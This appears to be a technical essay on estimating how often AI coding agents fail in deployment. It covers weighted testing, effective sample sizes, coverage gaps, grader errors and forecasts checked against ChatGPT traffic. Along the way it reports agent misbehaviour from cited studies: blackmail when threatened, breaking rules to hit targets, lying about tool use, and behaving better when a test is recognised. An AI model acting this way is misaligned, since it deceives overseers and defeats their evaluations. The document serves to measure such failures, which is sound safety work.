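A tester can also extrapolate from a small sample to a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate f(x) for each of several hundred prompts and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more prompts. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log f). Extreme-value theory suggests that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

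They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

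These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. Counting any useful answer requires sampling each prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by stopping early on prompts unlikely to reach the top ten. This suits a search for the worst prompt, but an estimate of the average rate still has to include the prompts the tester stopped sampling early.

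A deployment's failure rate is the average failure probability across its prompts, which can be far below the highest. If the worst of 90,000 prompts has a 50% chance of causing a failure, the average could be anywhere from 0.0006%, if all the others are safe, to 50%, if they are all equally risky. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which depends on all the prompts. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

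The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In the experiments, a language model wrote both sets of prompts, so the results apply to an artificial distribution. The company could forecast its own worst case only from sessions drawn at random from real use, not from its elicitation test.

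## When a few heavily weighted runs decide the result

In a weighted estimate, some runs count far more than others. In the company's test, a routine run has a weight of 4.745 and a blocked task has a weight of 0.002, so one routine run counts as much as about 2,400 blocked tasks. The weighting corrects the mix of scenarios, but it also makes the estimate depend on the results of a minority of the runs.

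### How much the runs are worth

The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each result has variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the weighted average has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², the same as a plain average of (Σw)² / Σw² results. This effective number of results equals the number of runs when the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest.

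The company's 1,000 weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 4,511, so the effective sample size is about 222, nearly all of it from the 200 routine runs.

The effective sample size of 222 depends only on the weights, whatever event the company is counting. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) illustrates the problem using runs drawn from the natural distribution. Every weight is then 1, so the effective sample size equals the number of runs, but the relative error still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

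They suggest including the event in the formula, which for a yes/no event means adding up only the weights of the runs in which it happened. The company's three events in stratum 2 each have a weight of 0.167, and its 100 events in stratum 3 each have a weight of 0.002. The weights sum to 0.7 and their squares to 0.0837, so the 103 events are equivalent to about six equally weighted ones.

This second figure matters more because the precision of an estimated rare-failure rate depends on how many failures it is based on. The relative standard error is roughly 1/√5.9, or 41%, which corresponds to the 0.03 percentage points calculated earlier. Reducing it to 10% would take an effective count of 100 failures, just as plain sampling takes about 100 actual failures.

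Neither figure accounts for failures that did not show up. Based only on the failures observed, the company's test is as precise as about 8,400 plain sessions. (The true effective sample size can exceed the number of runs, as Elvira and colleagues point out, although the standard formula never gives a value that high.) But if routine sessions fail 0.01% of the time, the test is only as precise as about 1,500 plain sessions, and there is a 98% chance that the 200 routine runs contain no failure that would reveal this lower precision.

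### More features, heavier weights

Weights become more uneven with every feature the tester skews. If a feature is present in 10% of real sessions and 50% of test runs, its weight is 0.2 when present and 1.8 when absent, so the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.64. For independent features, these means multiply. The weights average 1, so the effective sample size is about the number of test runs divided by the mean squared weight.

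| Skewed features | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 610 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 227 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 84 |
| 10 | 141 | 7 |

With ten features, sessions that have none of them make up 35% of use but only one in 1,024 test runs, so each such run gets a weight of 357. A test of 1,000 runs has a 38% chance of including no such run.

The mean squared weight somewhat overstates how many runs are needed. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, the number is roughly e^L, where L is the average of log w over natural scenarios. For the feature above, e^L is about 40 with ten such features, 1,600 with twenty and 2.5 million with forty. This growth is slower than the table implies but still exponential in the number of features.

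The number of runs needed for a rare event depends on an average over natural failures instead of all natural scenarios, with each weight divided by the event's true rate. Favouring the features of real failures in the test therefore reduces the number of runs needed, while skewing a feature that has nothing to do with failure only increases it.

### Failures that the test never drew

The greater danger is that heavily weighted failures exist but the test happened not to draw any, since one that was drawn would be hard to overlook.

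Suppose routine work fails once in 1,000 sessions, making the true failure rate in deployment about 0.16%. The company's 200 routine runs have an 82% chance of including no failures. In that case, the company would report a rate of about 0.07%, less than half the true rate, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. If one routine run failed, the estimate would be 0.54%, more than three times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate if the company repeated the test many times, but it runs the test only once.

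*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a test aimed at only one of two failure regions can be wrong in the same way. Suppose natural scenarios follow a standard normal distribution, and the system fails above 3 or below −2. The true failure rate is 2.4%, nearly all of it from below −2. If an automated search finds only the upper region and the test distribution is centred on 3, each run has about a 3 in 10 million chance of drawing a scenario below −2. A thousand runs would give an estimate of about 0.135% with a relative standard error of 6%, although the true rate is about 18 times as high.

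As with the zero in routine work, the standard error looks small because it reflects only the failures observed. Arief and colleagues show that as failures get rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the observed relative error probably grows only polynomially. They warn that common search methods, including the splitting methods described earlier, carry this risk when nobody can analyse the system well enough to know where it fails.

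In this example, the weights look fairly even among the failed runs but not across all the runs. Half of natural scenarios lie below zero, compared with about one test run in 740. This is harmless if the tester knows that scenarios below zero are safe. Otherwise, the test may have missed failures there, which is a good reason to calculate the effective sample size for all the runs as well as for the failed ones.

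Arief and colleagues address this problem by estimating an upper limit on the failure probability. They train a classifier to draw a boundary wide enough to contain every failure, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. The guarantee that this is an upper limit requires, roughly, that making a variable more extreme never turns a failure into a success. There is no obvious reason why a coding agent's failures would follow that pattern.

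Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that estimated variance is "fundamentally flawed" as a test of whether an estimate has settled. A small variance is necessary but not sufficient. One of their examples is equivalent to having 100 yes/no features, each present in 70% of natural scenarios and 50% of test scenarios. They estimated the average weight, which is known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

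*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to approach the true rate. The weight of a typical failure from real use, divided by the true failure rate, must be small compared with the number of runs. This means that if such a failure turned up in the test, it should add only a small fraction of the true rate to the estimate. For the company, a failure in stratum 2 adds about 24% of the true rate, which is already a lot. If routine work fails 0.01% of the time, about 12% of failures in real use are routine, and a single one in the test would add six times the true rate.

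### Five checks

These checks can expose a bad estimate, but a bad estimate may still pass all of them. The first four need no further agent runs.

1. Find the largest weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis divide it by the sum of the weights, average this share over repeated simulated draws, and suggest a limit such as 1%. The company's share is 0.47%. They also give a case in which the check fails. Suppose a test draws uniformly from a million scenarios, one of which makes up half of real use. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss that scenario, and every weight it does include will be 0.5. The tester should therefore work out the largest weight the design allows, as well as the largest one drawn.

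2. Calculate how much of the estimate comes from the top few runs. The company gets 71% of its estimate from three runs. There is no natural cut-off, but somebody should at least read those three transcripts.

3. Check that the weights average about 1. In the million-scenario example they average 0.5, so this check catches what the first one missed. With the company's three-feature generator, the average over 1,000 runs should fall between 0.86 and 1.14 about 95% of the time. As noted earlier, the check is useless in a stratified test with fixed numbers of runs, and it can miss wrong natural frequencies.

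4. Look at the tail of the weights. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest weights (94 of them in a test of 1,000 runs). Its shape parameter, k, measures how slowly very large weights die out. Above 0.5, the weights behave as if their variance were infinite. The researchers advise against relying on an estimate if k exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) in tests of fewer than about 2,000 runs, which is 0.67 for 1,000 runs. With k = 0.7, halving the error of a plain weighted average takes about ten times as many runs instead of four. The check suits weights that take many values, such as those from a classifier or a model's outputs. In the company's stratified test, the 94 largest weights are all 4.745, so there is no tail to fit.

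5. Double the number of runs. The standard error should fall by about 30%, and the new half should agree with the old one. An estimate that jumps when a single run arrives has not settled. But stability is weak evidence. If routine work fails once in 1,000 sessions, even 400 routine runs have a 67% chance of containing no failure, and a test centred on the wrong region will give the same wrong answer every time.

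Yang and colleagues had a related problem when measuring their method's accuracy. Rare, very large errors dominate the average squared error, and a limited number of repetitions may miss them. They therefore reported the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates.

### What the remedies cost

The most dependable remedy is to do more runs where the weights are high. The Neyman allocation of 638, 335 and 27 runs raises the effective sample size from 222 to about 705 and reduces the amount one routine failure adds to the estimate from 0.47 percentage points to 0.15. It again leaves fewer failures to study. Mixing in natural draws, as Hesterberg proposed, similarly limits the weights.

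A tester who uses a failure predictor can also make the sampling less extreme. Uesato and colleagues draw scenarios in proportion to p(x) · f̂(x)^α, normally with α = 1/2, and suggest that a lower α may work better if the predictor underestimates the failure rate. If two scenarios have predicted rates that differ by a factor of 10,000, their weights differ by a factor of 100 with α = 1/2 but only 10 with α = 1/4. The test with α = 1/4 will usually find fewer failures.

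Using coarser strata or basing the weights on fewer features also evens out the weights, but it can cause the same bias as merging strata 2 and 3. If the company left "the task is blocked" out of the weights for its three-feature generator, the estimate would rise from 0.069% to 0.525%, because half of the test runs are blocked. Stopping the generator from skewing a feature is safer than leaving that feature out of the weights.

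Another option is to cap the weights. The rule that Vehtari and colleagues use for comparison sets the cap at √n times the average weight, or about 32 times the average for 1,000 runs. In the ten-feature test, this lowers the mean squared weight from 141 to about 12. It also removes about 40% of the total weight, all of it from sessions with one feature or none. A cap can only lower the ordinary estimate, while it can bias a self-normalised estimate in either direction. The standard error does not include this bias. A company that caps its weights should also report the uncapped estimate and how much weight the cap removed.

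Vehtari and colleagues use a gentler method, smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with evenly spread values from the fitted curve, none higher than the largest original weight. They compared the methods on a simple one-dimensional problem, with 1,000 simulations per setting. Smoothing was always more accurate than leaving the weights alone, and more accurate than capping except in one setting where the cap suited the weights perfectly. Smoothing still introduces some bias. It also changes only the weights, so the estimate will miss routine failures if the test includes none.

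### Upper limits from a handful of events

A tester can calculate an upper limit from the company's results in several ways, and the answers differ by a factor of more than 20. These are all one-sided 95% limits:

| Method | Upper limit | Treatment of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for 103 events in 1,000 runs, scaled down to the weighted rate | 0.08% | Counts all events as equally informative |
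| Estimate plus 1.645 standard errors | 0.12% | Treats the zero in routine work as certain |
| Bootstrap within each stratum | 0.12% | Treats the zero in routine work as certain |
| Fay–Feuer | 1.5% | Allows for one more event at the largest weight |
| Separate exact limits, added together | 2.1% | Allows for the worst in every stratum at once |

The first three are not defensible here. The bootstrap resamples the observed runs to see how much the estimate varies, but any resample of 200 clean runs is also 200 clean runs, so the estimated failure rate never varies. Some software nevertheless switches to the bootstrap when data are scarce. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes the evaluation library GLIDE, in which normal-approximation intervals need about 50 human-labelled examples per stratum and the bootstrap covers smaller samples. A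 stratum can pass that threshold with 200 labels and still have no failures.

The last two limits are defensible. To get 2.1%, the company divides the 5% chance of error equally among the three strata, calculates an exact binomial limit for each, and adds up the weighted limits. The true rate will exceed this total in at most 5% of tests, however rare the individual events are. Fay–Feuer is less cautious, but its 1.5% is a reasonable choice if the company wants a single figure.

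A normal interval becomes defensible once every stratum that could matter either has a fair number of events or has been proven safe in some other way. All five methods assume independent runs, correct natural shares and correct grading. None of them covers sessions that could never have entered the test.

### Grading errors carry weights too

Suppose the company's automatic grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs. In 200 routine runs (stratum 1), it will raise one false alarm on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. One false alarm raises the raw test rate only from 10.3% to 10.4%, but it raises the weighted estimate from 0.07% to 0.54%. On average, false alarms in stratum 1 add about 0.47 percentage points, nearly seven times the original 0.07% estimate. The same error rate in stratum 3 adds only 0.0004 points.

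The company should therefore have someone check the flagged runs, starting with the most heavily weighted. At this error rate, the grader would flag about one routine run and four or five runs in stratum 2, of which three would be real failures. Reading those five or six transcripts would remove nearly all the error from false alarms. Reading the 100 flagged transcripts from stratum 3 would help much less, because the estimate would fall by only 0.01 points even if half of those flags were wrong.

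Checking only flagged runs can lower the estimate but never raise it. The grader may also have missed a failure, and one missed routine failure leaves the estimate 0.47 points too low. Someone also needs to read unflagged runs, starting with the most heavily weighted ones.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

A tester can also correct the grader's errors statistically. The classical method, known as Rogan–Gladen, reverses the formula for the measured rate given earlier:

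corrected rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This works poorly when the event is much rarer than the false alarms. The company would need human labels for about 9,100 harmless routine sessions to keep the uncertainty from the false positive rate down to 0.07 percentage points, which is still as large as the estimate. Even then, the number of false alarms in its 200 routine runs would vary by chance, so the company could not tell from subtracting the average whether this test had none, one or two.

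Shen and colleagues reduce the noise by estimating the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, and by restricting the error rates to a range that the human labels support. This introduces some bias, and it helps most when there are few labels. But if people found that the grader had raised two false alarms in 400 harmless routine sessions, the method's 75% range for the false alarm rate would run from about 0.3% to 1.2%, which is far too wide to correct a failure rate of 0.07%.

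Prediction-powered inference, the method behind GLIDE, takes the grader's average over a large set of runs and adds the average difference between human and grader on a labelled subset, without modelling the grader's error rates. If the sample is large enough, a poor grader widens the interval but does not invalidate it. Merad and colleagues tested this on 568 conversations with an AI assistant. Experts had judged 52.5% of them risky, and the automatic grader about 65.5%. With 100 human labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, while intervals based on the grader alone did so far less often.

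Half of those conversations were risky, so a random subset contained plenty of examples of every kind of error. The company's case is harder. Suppose its grader raises one false alarm in 200 routine runs and people check 20 of those runs at random. They have a 90% chance of missing the false alarm, which leaves the estimate at 0.54%. If they find it, the correction counts it ten times and the estimate becomes −4.2%. These estimates average out to the right answer, but neither is useful on its own.

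GLIDE also supports uneven labelling, which gives runs that are more likely to be misgraded a higher chance of human review. Each correction is then divided by the run's chance of review. The company could review every flagged run in strata 1 and 2, so that those corrections count once, and sample the rest. But if people read only 50 of the unflagged routine runs, any missed failure they found would count about four times and add 1.9 percentage points. Since there are only 200 routine runs, it would be better to read them all.

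## Scenarios with no natural counterpart, and natural situations the test leaves out

Weighting corrects for too many test scenarios of one kind and too few of another, but it can't correct for scenarios that are missing entirely from either real use or the test.

Suppose the company's engineers copy the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study, but the company's product gives the agent no access to email. The scenario never occurs in deployment, so p(x) and the weight are both zero, and the runs add nothing to the deployment rate however badly the agent behaves. They may still show what the agent can do, which would matter if the company later connected it to email. The main danger is that somebody sorts these runs into stratum 3 (blocked tasks with write access to production data), which would give each failure a weight of 0.002 instead of zero.

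The opposite problem is more serious. Suppose some customers let the agent use tools on their private networks, and the company's test environment has no copy of those tools. Sessions that use those tools occur in deployment but have q(x) = 0. If the agent destroys data in one of these sessions, the estimate doesn't count that failure, and the test results won't show that anything is missing.

### The positivity condition

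If the company repeated its test many times, the ordinary estimates would average out to a sum over only those scenarios that the test can draw:

Σ p(x) f(x) over x with q(x) > 0 = μ − Σ p(x) f(x) over x with q(x) = 0

The estimate is therefore unbiased exactly when q(x) is positive wherever p(x) · f(x) is positive. Statisticians call this kind of requirement positivity, or overlap. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the same result for judging a new decision rule from the logs of an old one, where the bias equals the expected reward from the actions the old rule never took.

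Under this condition, a tester can leave out sessions in which the event cannot happen, such as the company's read-only routine work. The self-normalised estimator has to include safe sessions too, so it requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x) is positive.

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural violations, where the data could never contain the relevant cases, from practical ones, where such cases are possible but scarce. The private networks are a structural violation, so running the same test for ten times as long would not help. A kind of session that the test draws once in 100,000 runs is a practical violation, which more runs or a better test distribution can fix. According to *Positivity* (2022), extra modelling assumptions can also help when cases are scarce.

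### Matching on features

If positivity is taken literally, almost every invented agent scenario violates it, because even a faithful imitation of a coding session will differ from every real one by at least a few words. If the company required exact matches, all its invented scenarios would have a weight of zero, and the test would cover none of its real sessions.

The tester has to match on chosen features instead. Let s stand for a scenario's features, such as its stratum. The weight becomes p(s) / q(s), and the estimate averages out to

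Σ p(s) × (average f among test scenarios with features s)

As with strata, this equals the deployment failure rate if, within each class, the agent fails as often on average in the test scenarios as in the real sessions. Invented scenarios meet that condition only if the details the features leave out don't affect the agent, or their effects cancel out.

That is a strong assumption for language models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on workplace tasks in which breaking a rule could help them reach a target. In two of the tasks, the agent analysed experimental data, checked whether the results met a statistical threshold and wrote a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A tester who matched on the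 type of work would put both tasks in one class. If the test contained only the journal version and real use was half of each, the estimate for that class would be 67% instead of the correct 36%. This is a single pair of tasks, with about two dozen runs of each, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

In the same study, the effects of wording partly cancelled out. Each task came in two versions, one that told the agent to make sure it reached the target and one that only mentioned what reaching it would mean. The graders' verdict differed between the versions in 80 of 473 pairs, but the changes went in both directions, so the overall misbehaviour rates were fairly close, at 34% and 29%. A tester who ignored the wording would be wrong about many individual scenarios but not far off on the average, and estimating a deployment rate requires only the average.

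Some features are too important to leave out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, wrote 35 scenarios in which an agent faces a threat, such as losing a tool, and has an opportunity to misbehave in response. They then removed the threat, the opportunity, or both.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
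| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |

Gemini responded to both features, while GPT-5.4 mini responded almost entirely to the opportunity. A company that changes its agent's underlying model should therefore recheck its choice of features.

The benchmark covers 35 of the 245 possible combinations of seven industries, five threats and seven kinds of opportunity. The researchers explain that some of the others are unrealistic. To estimate a deployment rate from such a test, someone would have to separate the untested combinations that never occur, which are harmless to omit, from those that do occur.

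### More features leave less overlap

Matching on more features can remedy this, but it makes positivity harder to satisfy. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) analyse this conflict in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Each added feature can make the comparison fairer, but it also makes a person's group easier to predict. If that prediction is nearly perfect, hardly anyone in one group has a counterpart in the other.

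The same reasoning applies to logged sessions and test scenarios. Suppose 500 unrelated details, such as a greeting in the request or a typo in a file, each occur in 60% of logged sessions and 50% of test scenarios. Each difference is small, but a classifier that uses all 500 details can tell logged sessions from test scenarios with 98.8% accuracy, given equal numbers of both.

D'Amour and colleagues prove a limit on how much overlap can then remain. The share of cases whose probability of belonging to a given group lies between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. With η = 0.1, that is 1.2% / 0.1, or 12%, so at least 88% of the scenarios would have a weight above 9 or below 1/9.

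The estimate needs overlap only in the features that affect the agent's failure rate. If only five of the 500 details matter, the tester can match on those five and ignore the rest, but it is hard to know which five they are.

### Checking whether the omitted details matter

The most direct check is to vary the details within a class and see whether the failure rate changes. The company could write 50 versions of its blocked tasks, with different industries, names and tones, and run each version ten times. If every version had the same 20% failure rate, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the agent failed in 40% of runs on half the versions and never on the others, the standard deviation would be about 23 points. In the second case, the company would look for what distinguishes the versions that fail and add it to the features.

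Paraphrases provide a useful baseline for measuring smaller effects. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares how often models changed their decisions after a reframing and after a mere rewording. Value-laden narration changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than rewording did, while vivid narration had no additional effect. Testers should still choose the rewordings carefully, because a logically equivalent change to the prompt in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%.

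This check is nearly useless for routine work, because 50 versions without a failure all look alike. The company could instead compare how often the agent does something more common that tends to precede a failure, such as looking for another credential.

People who know the product can also try to tell the test scenarios apart from logged sessions of the same class. If they are right only half the time, any remaining differences are at least not obvious. Williams and colleagues used a language model as the judge when they simulated the tools that OpenAI's internal coding agents use. They showed it a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time,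 records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

A classifier like the one used to estimate weights can do this on a larger scale, and the details it relies on are worth varying in the first check.

A third check uses a program to find the most similar test scenario for each logged session. Sessions without a close match may be missing from the test. Finding the most similar logged session for each test scenario likewise identifies scenarios that may have no natural counterpart. A match is close if the two are about as similar as a logged session and its nearest neighbour in the logs usually are. Someone should also read a sample of the pairs, because a program that compares texts may rate two sessions as nearly identical even when only one contains an access token that allows backups to be deleted.

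### Never observed is not the same as impossible

A tester who finds no match for a scenario in the logs can't conclude that p(x) is zero. By the rule of three, a class that is absent from N random sessions could still have a natural share as high as about 3/N. With 10,000 sessions, that limit is 0.03%. If the agent failed every time in that class, the class would add 0.03 percentage points to the deployment rate, almost half of the company's estimate. Williams and colleagues made a similar allowance when they preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic. They limited the prediction to misbehaviour with a frequency of at least about 0.003%, the limit given by 100,000 sessions with no cases.

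The 3/N limit applies to a single class that the tester defined in advance, and many unseen classes together can make up a much larger share of sessions. A rule from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates that share by dividing the number of classes that appear exactly once by N. If 200 of the 10,000 sessions are the only ones of their class, about 2% of future sessions will belong to classes that the logs don't contain.

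The tester needs more than a scenario's absence from the logs to call it impossible. A permission system that blocks the action would be enough, but only until somebody changes the permissions.

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose the company discovers that its three strata describe only 98% of real sessions. The other 2% are the ones on private networks. The 0.07% is then the failure rate among covered sessions, and

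μ = 0.98 × 0.07% + 0.02 × (failure rate in uncovered sessions)

The failure rate on the private networks is unknown but must lie between 0% and 100%, so the deployment rate is between about 0.07% and 2.07%.

Economists and statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value. According to *Causal Inference* (2017), William Cochran derived such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, and the economist Charles Manski developed them further in 1990.

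The width of the range equals the uncovered share, so it would stay at two percentage points however many more runs were added in the existing strata. The range is not a confidence interval and does not include sampling error. If the company uses its Fay–Feuer upper limit of 1.5% for the covered sessions, the upper bound on the deployment rate rises to about 3.5%.

### Narrowing the range

A justified limit on f(x) in the uncovered sessions can narrow the range a great deal. Ignoring sampling error, the company's upper bound depends on its assumption as follows:

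| Assumption about the uncovered 2% | Upper bound on the deployment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.07% |
| The agent fails in at most 20% of these sessions | 0.47% |
| At most 5% of these sessions give the agent any means of destroying data | 0.17% |
| At most 5% give it the means, and it fails in at most 20% of those | 0.09% |

The company can defend the 5% if it comes from permission records, which anyone can check without running the agent. The 20% is harder to defend. It is the highest failure rate the company has measured, taken from blocked production tasks, but the agent may fail more often with unfamiliar tools. Stronger assumptions give more powerful but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. He notes that better data can ease the dilemma. The company could collect such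 data by building copies of the most common private tools.

Another option is to assume that failure rates change gradually. Koo and colleagues studied how lower pesticide exposure would affect the risk of high blood pressure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Some reductions would have produced pesticide mixtures that were rare or absent in the data. Where the data were adequate, they estimated the outcome directly. Elsewhere, they started from a nearby case with adequate data and assumed the outcome differed from it by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. For one poorly supported reduction, they reached a different conclusion from an analysis that ignored the lack of data. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, used the same kind of assumption to evaluate decision rules and got tighter bounds than they could without it.

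Suppose the company has tested sessions with up to three connected tools, and the agent destroys data in 0.5% of those with three. If each further tool adds at most one percentage point, the failure rate with five tools is at most 2.5%. The one-point limit is an assumption, so the company should show how the bound changes with other values. A gradual change in the failure rate is also more believable when the number of tools varies than when text does, since a single block of text made a large difference in Qu and colleagues' tests of Claude Code.

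A tester can relax the feature-matching assumption in a similar way. *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) derives bounds for a target population that may differ from the studied one by up to a stated amount. If the true failure rate in the company's stratum 2 could be from a third of the measured 1% to three times as high, the estimate of 0.07% becomes a range from 0.04% to 0.17%. The measured rate for routine work is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero, so the company would have to state the possible difference there in percentage points.

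The company could also report 0.07% for the covered sessions alone. D'Amour and colleagues point out that dropping cases without counterparts generally changes what a study estimates. Reporting the narrower figure is acceptable if the company states next to it that it applies only to covered sessions and excludes the other 2%.

### New tools and permissions

p(x) can't be estimated from logs for situations that don't exist yet. Williams and colleagues point out that oversampling risky conversations from the logs would not solve this if the old conversations don't bring out the new risk.

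Suppose the company plans to let customers give the agent administrator access for a session. It can test this situation in advance, and finds that the agent destroys data in 25 of 500 runs, or 5%. What it doesn't know is how often customers will use the option. The company should therefore publish a table of deployment rates under stated shares, not a single rate that hides a guess:

| Assumed share of sessions with administrator access | Deployment rate | Range, given the uncertainty in the 5% |
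|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.075% | 0.073% to 0.077% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% to 0.14% |
| 5% | 0.32% | 0.23% to 0.43% |
| 20% | 1.06% | 0.71% to 1.5% |

The last column uses a 95% interval for the 5% failure rate. The whole table depends on the other sessions keeping their rate of 0.07%, but that rate could change if the new option also affects what customers ask the agent to do in ordinary sessions.

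The deployment rate doubles once administrator access reaches about 1.4% of sessions. The people planning the launch may find it easier to judge whether the share will exceed 1.4% than to predict it exactly. The company can also limit administrator access to 1% of sessions at first, which would make the 1% in the table an enforced maximum instead of a forecast.

### Whether to report a deployment rate at all

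Li and colleagues, who ran the journal and grant tasks, state that their benchmark can compare models and detect changes between versions but does not support absolute estimates of incident rates in deployment. They are right, because the test has 40 invented scenarios and no deployment logs. Nobody knows what share of real use the scenarios cover, so the incident rate in deployment could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

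A second argument for giving no rate is that people tend to repeat a number without the conditions it depends on. Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers report exact findings that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. He considers why researchers might do this and concludes that the practice has appeal in limited contexts at most.

Without a reweighted estimate, whoever decides whether to launch an agent will still use some number, and probably a worse one. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that an agent scoring 90% on a benchmark can be expected to score 70% to 80% in production. The rule doesn't account for how often a particular company's sessions run into faults. A manager at the coding company might forecast incidents from the raw test rate, or expect none because routine work had no failures.

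This reply is convincing if the tester has logs. A range from 0.07% to 2.07% is wide but can still guide a decision. If the company could accept the lower figure but not the upper one, it should add the private tools to the test before paying for more runs in the existing strata. A tester with no basis for p(x) should instead publish the conditional rates, a description of each scenario and a table of deployment rates under stated shares, so that readers who know their traffic can pick the shares that match it.

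## Checking the estimate against deployment data

A deployment rate is a forecast, so once the agent is in use the company can find out whether it was right. This is worth doing even if the weights are perfect, because weights correct the mix of scenarios and nothing else. If the agent acts differently in the test than in use, the estimate will be wrong on average by

Σ W_h × (f_h in the test − f_h in use)

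An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and simulated tools that respond oddly may make it behave better or worse. Suppose the company's agent recognises half of its test runs in every stratum and never destroys data in those runs. All the failures then come from the other half, so if the agent never suspects a test in real use, the true rate is 0.14% rather than the estimated 0.07%. If it recognises 90% of the runs, the true rate is 0.7%. The test results, weights and standard error would be the same whether the agent recognised none, half or 90% of the runs.

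### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made forecasts for ChatGPT by replaying old conversations with an unreleased model, then checked the forecasts against deployment data. They drew user turns uniformly from real traffic, so every weight is 1, and their results show how large the errors can be when the test needs no reweighting.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools. A language model with a fixed prompt graded each reply. After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, they ran the same graders on about 700,000 real conversations. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

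They compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumed each rate would stay the same as in the previous model's deployment. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test similar to an elicitation test, made of real prompts that had provoked failures before. This test covered only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the replay's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. In the nine categories covered by both methods, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard prompts 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the test could not predict any change. For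 the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates still held (p = 0.66). Its forecast was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The replay therefore has an advantage when a new model behaves differently, but a tester can't know in advance which behaviours will change.

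The largest error was for calculator hacking, a behavior first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model pretends to search the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 3.2.

The replay was more accurate than the forecasts from hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers say this result should not be called confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

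### Converting test scores with a fitted curve

The hard prompts give failure rates far above those in production, and the gap varies widely between categories. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4. The last three columns are rates per 100,000 turns:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Actual rate | Forecast from hard prompts | Forecast from replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
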